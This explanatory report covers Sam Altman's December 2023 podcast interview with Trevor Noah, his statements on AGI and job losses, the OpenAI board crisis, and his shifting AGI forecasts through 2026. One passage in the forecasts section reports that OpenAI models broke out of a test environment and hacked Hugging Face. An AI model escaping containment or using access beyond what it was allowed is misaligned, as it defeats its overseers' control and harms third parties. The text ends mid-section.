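# Sam Altman on AGI and jobs in Trevor Noah's "What Now?" podcast, December 2023

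## What was the interview, and what had Altman already said about AGI and jobs?

On 7 December 2023 the comedian Trevor Noah, a former host of the American satirical programme "The Daily Show", released an interview with Sam Altman on his Spotify podcast "What Now?". Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. They talked for an hour and a quarter about Altman's firing the month before, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), and what would happen to the people whose work it took over.

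Altman came to AI from investing. He was president of Y Combinator, a firm that backs start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, in 2015, according to the speaker's biography in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024). The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made him the public face of the AI boom. By the time he spoke to Noah, he had spent most of a year answering questions about AI and employment, so his views on the subject were not new.

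### The board crisis

OpenAI's chief executive could lose his job overnight because of the company's unusual structure. A nonprofit board governed the whole organization, including the commercial arm OpenAI had added in 2019 to raise capital. The independent directors held no equity, and their task was to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, regardless of the effect on investors' returns.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported that day.

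More than 700 employees signed a letter saying they would resign and follow Altman and Brockman if the board did not bring them back. According to Fortune (2024), Murati's name was first on the letter, closely followed by that of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was one of the four directors behind the firing and publicly expressed regret for it on 20 November. Microsoft, which had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, hired Altman and Brockman but lost them a couple of days later, according to WRAL TechWire. Early on 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board.

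Altman and Taylor announced Altman's formal return a week later, on 29 November, in messages to staff. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board, and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened. On 8 December, the day after Noah's episode came out, Taylor named the law firm that would conduct the review. Altman therefore spoke to Noah while the reason he had lost his job was still officially unresolved.

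Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University and another of the four directors, gave a fuller account in May 2024, reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. By her account, the conflict peaked in October 2023, after she co-published a paper that presented the safety work of Anthropic, a rival company, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She rejected the popular theory that some technical advance had frightened the directors.

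Toner was on the losing side of the dispute, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Still, her account fits the reason the board gave on the day, as well as a later article in The Atlantic that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the Atlantic article's finding that Altman "had not been forthcoming" with the board on a range of issues, including a breach of the protocols of OpenAI's own Deployment Safety Board. This is relevant to jobs because much of Altman's reassurance about them depends on OpenAI releasing its systems carefully.

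By December 2023 the directors had said little in public about why they had fired Altman, beyond their original charge that he had not been candid with them. Altman had given at least one interview since his return, and PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* was unimpressed by it. He was more forthcoming with Noah, at least about how the firing had felt. The Los Angeles Times' *Sam Altman tells Trevor Noah what he really thinks about his ouster* (2023) calls the conversation one of his first major interviews since the crisis. The conversation was amiable. Noah is an entertainer, not an economist or an AI researcher, and he asked the hardest question about work near the end, when he compared Altman's dismissal with what AI might do to other people. Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him ‘be better’*, built a news report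 for Fortune around that exchange the same day.

### AGI, superintelligence and what counts as a forecast

The term "AGI" has never been very clear, which limits how clear Altman's claims about it can be. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition compares AI with humans at paid work and requires it to operate largely by itself. *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an OpenAI essay from February 2023, describes AGI more loosely as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

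A system could meet the essay's definition of AGI but not the Charter's. For example, it might beat nearly every specialist in written exams in law, medicine and physics, but only when a person gives it each question and decides what to do with the answer. It would arguably count as AGI under the essay's wording, but not under the Charter's, because it is not autonomous and most people earn their living from work it cannot do, such as wiring a house or running a hospital ward overnight. Someone who forecast AGI with the essay in mind could say the forecast had come true when that system appeared, while a reader who had the Charter in mind would have no reason to agree.

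Another version appeared in October 2023, when Altman and Murati spoke at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Say AI Will Be Able to Do Any Job Within 10 Years*, which relies on the Journal's report, says the two expected AI to be able to do any job a human can do within the next ten years. "Any job" is much stricter than "most economically valuable work", but it is a journalist's paraphrase, so Altman should not be held to the exact wording. His use of "AGI" shifted again in later years. In April 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI published new principles with less about AGI than the Charter.

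Superintelligence is the stage after AGI, when AI is far more capable than any human in almost every field. OpenAI's essay describes the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", with progress likely to continue beyond it. The distinction matters for jobs because an AGI good enough to help build its successor could, by the essay's reasoning, bring major changes surprisingly quickly. An economy that might have coped with AGI would then have little time to prepare for superintelligence.

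OpenAI's answer to the problem of speed was iterative deployment, which meant releasing successively stronger systems. OpenAI argued in the essay that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. Altman made the same case to Lex Fridman in March 2023. "We want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low," he said, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. OpenAI conceded in the essay that the balance between the benefits and risks of deployment might shift, and said it would then significantly change its plans for continuous release.

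Releasing systems one after another gives people time to adjust only if the intervals are long compared with the time they need to retrain or move, but the essay sets no minimum interval. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on its GPT-3.5 model in November 2022 and released the much stronger GPT-4 four months later, which is enough time to get used to a chatbot but not to change careers.

Altman's statements about the future include both forecasts and hopes. The usual way to tell them apart is a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance that decides whether a forecast came true. It needs at least a date and something to measure. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, came close to meeting that standard at the October conference when he predicted that within ten years AI could handle "80% of 80%" of the jobs that existed then. Taken literally, and assuming all jobs are the same size, that is 64%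 of the work done at the time, by 2033. People would still have to agree on how to count the tasks in a job, but the prediction could be shown to be wrong.

Even then, it would be a claim about what AI can do, not about who has work. Economists call an occupation exposed if current AI can do a large share of its tasks, but exposure by itself does not put anyone out of work. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated in March 2023 that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, but it did not forecast that 300 million people would lose their jobs.

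### What he had said about work

Altman has admitted that an early forecast of his about AI was wrong. At a Wall Street Journal conference in 2014, he said he was comforted that computers and humans are good at different things. He said a computer doctor would be better with numbers, but no machine was close to being "any good" at cases that called for empathy, creativity or judgement. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) reports that he conceded at the same conference in October 2023 that "Creativity has been easier for AI than people thought." By then he was selling a system that wrote poems and consoled people about sick relatives. He had misjudged which kinds of work were safe, which is a reason to be careful with his later reassurances.

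In the March 2023 conversation, Fridman asked Altman whether the replacement of jobs worried him. Altman said it did, and named customer service as a category that AI could affect massively, where he could see "way fewer jobs relatively soon". He added, "I'm not even certain about that. But I could believe it." The remark is more specific than most of his on the subject because it names an occupation and a direction, but it gives no number or date, though people sometimes cite it as a prediction that call centres would empty. He was firmer on the general point that AI would "make a lot of jobs just go away", as every technological revolution does, while improving others and creating new ones that are hard to picture in advance. If the new jobs were better, he was "not nervous about it at all".

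Altman was optimistic about programmers from the start. Fridman suggested that if AI made each programmer ten times as productive, the world would need far fewer of them. Altman answered that if people could have ten times as much code for the same price, they would use even more.

The number of workers in a trade equals the output customers want divided by the output of each worker. If AI triples each programmer's output, the number of programmers stays the same when demand for software also triples, and doubles when demand grows sixfold. In June 2023, at an Economic Times event in India, Altman said that tripling the supply of software would come nowhere near meeting demand, and that he expected the same in many other fields. Call centres have less room for this kind of growth, since the number of calls about broken products is limited by how many products break. Altman did not draw this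 contrast himself, but it would explain how he could fear for customer service jobs and not for programming jobs.

He offered no figures for the unmet demand. A more serious problem is that the arithmetic protects programmers only as long as the extra output still needs a programmer. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are 'very good at doing tasks'* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying in June that current systems were "not very good at all at doing whole jobs". He compared a programmer using them to the manager of a team of extremely junior developers, each able to do a single one-minute task at a time. Someday, he said, the tasks would take ten minutes, and then an hour. The human would still have to decide what to build and how the pieces fitted together, but he added, "And, you know, maybe it eventually learns that, too."

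If it does learn that, machines rather than workers will meet the new demand for software. Altman left that possibility open. His progression from one minute to ten minutes to an hour is about the closest he came in 2023 to something measurable, though he gave no dates for the steps.

Altman seemed more worried about the pace of change. He said in India that people could adapt to "any amount of labor market change" over two generations, but that AI might be different because the change could come so fast. A very fast change, he said, would require a new "socioeconomic contract". By October this had become his main theme. He told the Tech Live audience that about half of all jobs disappear or change completely every century or so, and that this didn't scare him at all, but that society had to confront the speed of the change. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, excerpted by OODA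 Loop, he said the changes could hit some people harder than others even if society as a whole did better, and that those people would find the bargain hard to accept. "We are really going to have to do something about this transition," he said.

He did not say what. The one concrete measure he had talked about that year was universal basic income, a flat payment from the government to everyone regardless of wealth or work. He had told Fridman that it could cushion a dramatic transition, and that OpenAI was sponsoring a large study of it. He had also called it "not a full solution", because people work for many reasons besides money. By the autumn of 2023, he thought millions of people might need help quickly, but he regarded basic income as a small part of the answer.

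Altman's last public appearance before the firing was on 16 November, at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he called current AI tools "not that powerful" and said they did not need heavy regulation. He said the time for collective global supervision might come when a model could match the output of a whole company, then a country, then the world. Like the Charter, this measures progress by the work a model can do rather than by its cleverness. He did not say when a model might match even a company's output.

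When Fridman asked about his weaknesses as head of OpenAI, Altman said that he was rather disconnected from "the reality of life for most people", and that he probably felt the impact AGI would have on them less than others would. Nine months later, Noah asked Altman, who had been dismissed less than three weeks earlier, to remember what that had been like.

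## What did Altman tell Noah about AGI, jobs and the transition?

In the closing minutes, Noah pointed out that Time magazine had just named Altman its CEO of the Year, and that Altman would have a great deal of power over the future. He implored Altman to "continue to remember that feeling you had when you were fired", because the technology he was creating would put many people in a similar position. Noah said he could see Altman's humanity, and hoped he would think about this constantly as he worked.

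Altman answered that early on the Saturday morning after his firing, unable to sleep, he had written himself a question. As Mollman reports it, he asked what he could learn that would help him "be better when other people go through a similar thing and blame me", as he was then blaming the board. He told Noah that he had learned plenty of smaller lessons, but that the empathy he had gained and his "recompilation of values" were "a blessing in disguise", though at a "painful cost".

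Altman was in Las Vegas for the Formula One Grand Prix and took the board's call in his hotel room with no idea what it was about. So many messages followed that his phone crashed (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman’s iphone crashed after he was fired from OpenAI*, 2023). He flew back to California. On Saturday morning, less than a day after the board fired him, a couple of its members called to ask whether he would like to talk about coming back, according to the Los Angeles Times. He told Noah that he had "really complicated feelings" about returning but found that he wanted to. The negotiations took several more days.

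### What the answer commits him to

Altman implicitly conceded that people would lose their jobs and hold him responsible by saying "when other people go through a similar thing", not "if". Chief executives don't often say that about their own product. But he did not say that those people would be right to blame him, or how many would lose their jobs, when, or in which trades.

Mollman's article also quotes two men who were blunter than Altman that autumn. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that "there will come a point where no job is needed". Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, predicted "the largest displacement of human labor in the history of capitalism" and a lot of anger with it. The article's headline has Altman learning to be better when others blame him for "AI-fueled job losses", but that phrase is Fortune's. Noah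 raised the subject of jobs in his question, and Altman accepted the comparison without elaborating.

Altman's expression of empathy is compatible with almost any policy. An executive could feel terrible for every dismissed clerk and still release the next model on the same day, at the same price, to the same employers. Empathy would commit Altman to something only if it changed a decision, such as by leading him to hold back a product until customers had a plan for their staff, pay for retraining, or publish an estimate of which occupations the next system would affect. He offers no such measure in either news report.

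Altman told Noah that the way his firing was handled had felt "super unfair". The board had given him no warning and only a vague reason. He could have drawn the missing policy from that complaint, by concluding that other people should get notice, an explanation and some say before a machine takes over their work. American law already requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In most of these cases, though, OpenAI sells the tool and the employer decides whom to dismiss. The board is therefore a poor model for the position Altman will be in when people blame him, because the directors chose to fire one particular man and could reverse the decision, as they did.

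A bigger difference between Altman and the people Noah had in mind is that Altman's skills kept their value after he was fired. Microsoft hired him within days, and most of his staff threatened to follow him. A customer service agent who loses her job to a chatbot may find that every similar employer is buying one too, leaving no market for her skills. Altman had said in March that he was cut off from how most people live. Being fired may have taught him how dismissal feels, but it could not have taught him much about having skills that employers no longer need.

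### AGI and the speed of change

Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Fortune reports a date for AGI. Altman probably gave none, or nothing firm enough to print, since a date from him would have been news and the Los Angeles Times included his feelings about Taylor Swift among its five takeaways. But the two articles quote only about 350 of his words, and an hour and a quarter of conversation runs to more than 10,000. Only the recording could settle whether he mentioned a date.

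The two articles also don't define AGI or distinguish it from the AI already on sale. When Altman talked to Noah about what "these systems" would do, he could have meant better versions of ChatGPT or something that would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter. The distinction matters less for jobs, because the customer service losses he had described to Fridman in March did not depend on AGI, and Noah's appeal was about people losing their jobs to the technology, whether or not it was AGI.

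There is even less evidence of what Altman said about how fast the effects would come. According to a machine-generated summary of the episode, he expected AI to change less in the short term than people think because of inertia, the tendency of people and firms to keep working and buying as before. The press quotations do not confirm this, but it is plausible because he said much the same in a 2024 talk at Stanford University. In a clip from that talk, STVP's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he says that major technologies, including AI, tend to change life less than people expect at first and more than they expect later. Forecasters have a similar old rule of thumb, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara.

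Inertia of this kind mostly sets in after people have tried the product. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after a launch so low-key that some OpenAI employees did not know about it, according to Business Insider. But a firm that wants a chatbot to handle its insurance claims has to connect it to its records, find out how often it is wrong, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and rewrite procedures written for a person at each step. Until then, the firm needs roughly the staff it had before.

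A delay caused by inertia helps if people use it to prepare, but can otherwise make the adjustment harsher. Suppose a company employs 1,000 clerks, about 50 of whom leave voluntarily each year, and AI will eliminate half the posts within ten years. If the posts go at an even rate, that is 50 a year, and the company can avoid dismissals by not replacing the people who leave. But if inertia holds everything up for eight years, during which the company goes on hiring as usual, the same 500 posts all go in the last two. That is 250 a year against 50 leavers, so 400 people lose their jobs.

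Altman seems to have seen this danger. In the Stanford clip he immediately adds that he worries about how fast society can adapt, and about how long it will take to work out a new social contract "versus how long we get to do it". This fits his warnings earlier in 2023 about the speed of the transition, and it is consistent with expecting change to start slowly. By August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he was saying that the economy had far more inertia than he had expected. If the summary of the Noah episode is right, he had foreseen in 2023 that inertia would slow the change but underestimated by how much.

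### Release, access and a public say

The blurb for *Sam Altman*, the episode of *What Now? with Trevor Noah*, lists AI's "potential for evil if not governed properly" among the subjects discussed. The news reports don't include what Altman thought proper governance would be, or anything he may have said about gradual release. His position that year is on record in OpenAI's February essay, in which the company proposed to release its systems in steps and said it wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared".

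Access to AI is different from a say in how it is governed. In December 2023, anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free, but that gave them no vote on when its successor would be released or what employers were allowed to do with it. A copywriter could learn the tool well and still have no say in whether her agency kept her on. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a public representative was its nonprofit board, which had just tried to overrule its chief executive and failed. Whatever Altman told Noah about a public say, the events they had discussed for much of the hour reflected poorly on the existing arrangements.

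### Hopes and warnings

Altman said much more about the good that AI would do. He told Noah it would be "a force to combat injustice in the world", because the systems would not have the deep flaws all humans have. They could be made "far less racist, far less sexist, far less biased", he said, and would also be "a force for economic justice".

Altman's claim about bias is fairly modest. He said that people would be able to make systems less biased than humans, which leaves open whether the companies selling them would do so. A system that learns from human writing can pick up human prejudices and still be less biased than people if its makers can measure the prejudice and reduce it through training, which is hard to do with a hiring manager. But a biased system used by thousands of employers would turn down the same kind of applicant everywhere, while a biased manager affects only one office,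 so the system may have to be much fairer than the average person before the world is better off.

"Economic justice" is a much larger promise, and fairer machines would not deliver it. A screening program that treats equally qualified applicants alike doesn't help them if the job no longer exists. If AI takes over a lot of paid work, whether the result is just depends mainly on who owns the systems and how governments tax and share the proceeds. Altman's other regular hope is abundance, in which cheap intelligence and cheap energy together lower the price of almost everything. Neither the Los Angeles Times nor Fortune quotes him on it here, but OpenAI's February essay had listed increased abundance among the things AGI could bring. Lower prices would not be enough either, because people without wages would still need some other income, and by then Altman regarded basic income as just a small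 part of the answer.

Noah asked whether anyone could make AI completely safe, and what Altman's nightmare was. Altman said safety was a balance of risks and benefits, and that people keep flying although planes sometimes crash and keep taking medicines although they have side effects. He expected the same of AI, saying, "I think things will go really wrong with AI." He said people had to prevent existential risks, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity as nuclear weapons might.

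The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but aircraft and medicines are among the most heavily regulated products. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of plane until an aviation authority has certified it, and a company cannot sell a new drug until it has satisfied a regulator with trials. Three weeks earlier, Altman had told a summit that current AI tools did not need heavy regulation. He could fairly reply that nobody certified the first aeroplanes either, and that the rules came once planes could kill a lot of people. In that case, the comparison supports strict rules for AI later, and the disagreement is about when to introduce them.

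The comparison with flying also fits accidents better than unemployment. A passenger who accepts a small risk gets the flight in return, but when a company replaces its clerks, they bear the loss while the company keeps the savings or passes them to its customers. Society can gain overall while the clerks end up much worse off, as Altman had said in October. In his answer to Noah, he distinguished harms that people should tolerate for the benefits from a catastrophe they must prevent. In the remarks the press quoted, he did not say which category mass unemployment would belong to.

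### Which claims can events check?

Altman's claim about bias comes closest to a proper forecast. Researchers could test it by giving the same job applications to an AI system and to human recruiters, changing only the names, and comparing how much each favored one group over another. Altman gave no deadline, but he spoke of what was possible, so one system that showed clearly less bias than the recruiters across a range of such tests would be strong evidence that he was right.

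Even if Altman made the claim about inertia, it needs more revision, because "less than people think" doesn't specify which people or how long the short term is. Khosla's prediction isn't a suitable benchmark, because inertia concerns what employers do with AI. A testable version would compare a job-loss forecast published in late 2023 with actual losses over a fixed period, perhaps three years.

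Other remarks Altman made are too vague to be proved wrong. What he wrote in his note would be true whether one dismissed copywriter blamed him or ten million did. "Really wrong" could mean anything from a lawsuit to a disaster that kills thousands. He was surely right on the mildest reading of both remarks, so neither earns him much credit as a forecaster.

Altman's prediction of "economic justice" is only a hope without a measure, such as the share of national income that goes to wages. His statement that humanity must prevent an existential catastrophe is a judgement about what matters most, so no event could refute it. His note to himself is a resolution, and only what he does when people lose their jobs will show whether he keeps it.

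## When did Altman expect AGI, and how has that forecast fared?

In January 2024, six weeks after the Noah interview, Altman said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", and that it would change both the world and jobs "much less than we all think". Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says Human-Tier AI Is Coming Soon*, called this timeline both vague and optimistic. He compared it with a more specific forecast from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, who gave even odds of AGI by 2028.

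Altman has returned to the subject many times since. His predicted dates have moved closer, but he has not always been predicting the same thing.

### The forecasts, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Fridman asked him when humanity would build AGI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he used to love speculating about that but had come to think the question was "very poorly formed", because people defined AGI so differently. He thought it made more sense to ask when a system would be able to do some particular thing. He still said he expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner, that people in 2024 would find remarkable, but he gave no test for whether a system met that description.

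When Fridman pressed him, Altman said that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had changed the world's expectations but not the world, and that a major transition was "part of what AGI implies". He asked whether the global economy felt materially different from before GPT-4, and Fridman agreed that it did not. Altman said a system that could significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery would impress him personally. He set no threshold for the transition or the increase in discovery, but an outsider could look for both.

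At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". He now described AGI as an early milestone, with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence. Heath's Verge article *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* reports that Altman had recently hinted that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025, and had said that superintelligence could come "in a few thousand days". Two thousand days from the summit is mid-2030, and three thousand is early 2033.

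In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI alone had published two definitions of AGI, so his meaning was unclear. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a post from later that year, he wrote that humanity was close to building "digital superintelligence", and that 2026 would probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". In September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", according to Fortune (2025).

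2025 ended without an announcement of AGI. Altman had said only that it could come by then, so his forecast did not fail, but he gets no credit for it either. He answered questions at an Indian Express event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, according to the date given in *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026). Krasnova reported in *"I'm not a pessimist." Sam Altman on white-collar jobs* that he said AGI seemed quite close and superintelligence only a few years away. His evidence was that within a year OpenAI's models had gone from school mathematics to research problems nobody had answered before. If "a few" means three in both of his estimates, his date for superintelligence moved from early 2033 to early 2029 in little more than a year.

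"We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast released on 25 July, days after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, said the break-in did not prove that the singularity had arrived.

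Altman made his most precise forecast in August, when he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), a newsletter item on his interview with TIME magazine. On 3 September OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". That spring he had still placed AGI in the future, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". Altman was a little more careful than Brockman, telling Allen (2026) in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that inventing things, as Astra could, was very AGI-like, but not calling it AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning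 of 'sobering' AI*.

Since then Altman has talked mostly about what comes after AGI. On 30 November he and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it. Two days later, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported his view that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. These positions are consistent only if a model can be smarter than every person and still fall well short of superintelligence.

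In July Altman placed humanity inside the singularity, but on a podcast released on 6 December he said it was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defines the singularity as the point where AI exceeds human control and comprehension, a stricter standard than self-improvement. That may be why he later placed it in the future, although both definitions are the journalists' and not Altman's. He also told the podcast's hosts that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029.

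### Did he lower the bar?

After the DealBook interview, Heath complained that Altman still used the term AGI but now meant something more modest by it. In early 2023, OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities". Less than two years later, Altman said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". Heath wrote that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use the word superintelligence for what they had previously called AGI.

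Heath also pointed to a financial motive. OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft bound it to an exclusive relationship until it officially declared AGI, so the declaration was, in his words, "an escape hatch". Declaring superintelligence would not have released it. A lower bar for AGI would therefore let OpenAI leave sooner. The Verge had heard that the company meant to combine its language models and call the result AGI.

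*OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'*, another Verge article, from early 2025, cites reports that Microsoft counted a system as AGI only if it could generate $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was not making a profit, and Altman said it was losing money even on its $200-a-month subscription. If the reports were right, playing down AGI at a conference would not have freed OpenAI from any obligations.

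The best reply to Heath is that Altman held this view before the DealBook interview. OpenAI's February 2023 essay, the source of the grand language, also placed AGI on a continuum. At Davos, Altman had already said that AGI would change less than people thought. He had told Fridman that the word was badly defined and that people should discuss specific capabilities instead, which would be odd advice if he hoped to profit from redefining it. He had also said that he did not expect the first AGI to be able to answer the deepest questions in physics, even with a yes or no.

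This reply counts against the charge that he invented a less ambitious definition of AGI in December 2024 to suit the contract, but it doesn't explain why his own test changed. In March, his idea of AGI included a major transition, and he dismissed GPT-3.5 as a candidate because the world had not changed. In December, he thought AGI could arrive and leave the world mostly as it was, though he said at DealBook that a lot might change after the first couple of years, once society's inertia wore off. But if economic change is part of the definition, a system isn't AGI until that change happens, whatever the reason for the delay. Altman did lower his standard for AGI that year, and we can only guess why.

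At the Astra launch, a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* recounts that Altman had earlier told Forbes "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that many medium-sized breakthroughs were still needed.

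OpenAI loosened its definition of AGI after the Microsoft deal changed, which suggests the deal wasn't the main reason the definition was loose. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now uses it as one. That is plausible for a term used at a product launch, but AI has also progressed so unevenly that an honest person could have trouble saying what counts as AGI.

The shift affects how to read Altman's reassurances about work. He said at Davos that AGI would change jobs less than people think. Under the Charter's definition, this was a startling claim, because it meant that machines could outperform people at most paid work and leave employment much as it was. If he meant something more like a very good assistant, the claim was far easier to believe but far less comforting, because it left out what would happen when stronger systems came.

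### Has AGI arrived?

The case for saying yes is strongest in mathematics. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The same day it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is intractable to improve even slightly on the standard approximate methods. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years found a completely new construction in the proof. In late November OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.

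These results settle two of Altman's forecasts. He had said that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and it did. He had also predicted that models would do things people cannot by 2030, and a proof that the field's specialists had failed to find for two decades seems a fair example, about four years early. Both forecasts were better for describing particular capabilities instead of AGI, as he had recommended to Fridman.

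Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a more ordinary test in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

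A model can be excellent at proofs and mediocre at reports, partly because proofs are easy to check. A computer can confirm that each step follows, so a model can discard thousands of bad ideas without human help. No program can confirm that a report has picked out the finding that matters. The successes in mathematics also came with many failures. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. That success rate is impressive in mathematics but would be unacceptable in a job such as accounting.

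Epoch's result is also limited because it comes from one small employer, whose exacting standards many capable people would fail to meet. Two of the Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Epoch didn't test the unreleased model that wrote the October manuscripts, and that model might have done better.

Even so, the Charter's definition has not been met. The best public models could not reliably match a research group's staff even at desk work, which should suit them, and much other paid work is physical. In his 2025 post, Altman expected robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027 at the earliest, and he had told Fridman it would be "depressing" to have AGI and still need a human for everything physical. He evidently thought AGI might arrive without robots. Under the Charter's definition, that could hardly happen unless machines took over nearly all desk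 work. The stricter "any job" forecast from October 2023 is also unmet, but its deadline is 2033.

The February 2023 essay's phrase, "generally smarter than humans", is harder to apply. People could reasonably say that OpenAI's unreleased model qualifies if they think of intelligence as solving hard problems, or that nothing qualifies yet if they think it includes knowing when your own first draft is bad. More test results won't settle this disagreement unless people first agree on what "generally" covers.

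OpenAI has never offered a numerical measure of AGI, but in their November post Altman and Brockman suggested that labs track progress towards superintelligence by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be. The score would let outsiders compare one model with the next, but on its own it can't show whether a model could do a nurse's or a lawyer's job.

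The deadline in the forecast Altman gave TIME is still a few weeks away. OpenAI would decide internally, using its own definition, whether it had reached AGI, so outsiders may be unable to verify even an explicit announcement.

One of the two markers Altman gave Fridman was faster scientific progress. Because of AI, mathematics and theoretical computer science are moving much faster than they were in March 2024. It is unclear whether the same will happen in sciences that depend on slow experiments, and Altman admitted on the December podcast that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology. The other marker was an economy that feels materially different, and Altman says the economy has changed more slowly than he expected.

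## Has work changed as Altman expected?

Since 2025 Altman has continued to predict that AI will take over many of today's jobs and that people will find new ones. His view of how soon the losses will come has changed, and so has how worried he sounds about them.

### His statements since 2025

In August 2025 Altman told the video journalist Cleo Abram that "some classes of jobs will totally go away". But he also said he would feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history" if he were graduating that year, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*. He worried more about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain. The next month he said AI could replace 40% of jobs, though NDTV's *'We'll Find New Things To Do'* gives no deadline for that figure. On American television that December he said jobs might change over "pretty fast" but that he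 had "no doubt" people would find new ones, as Fore (2025) reported in *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*.

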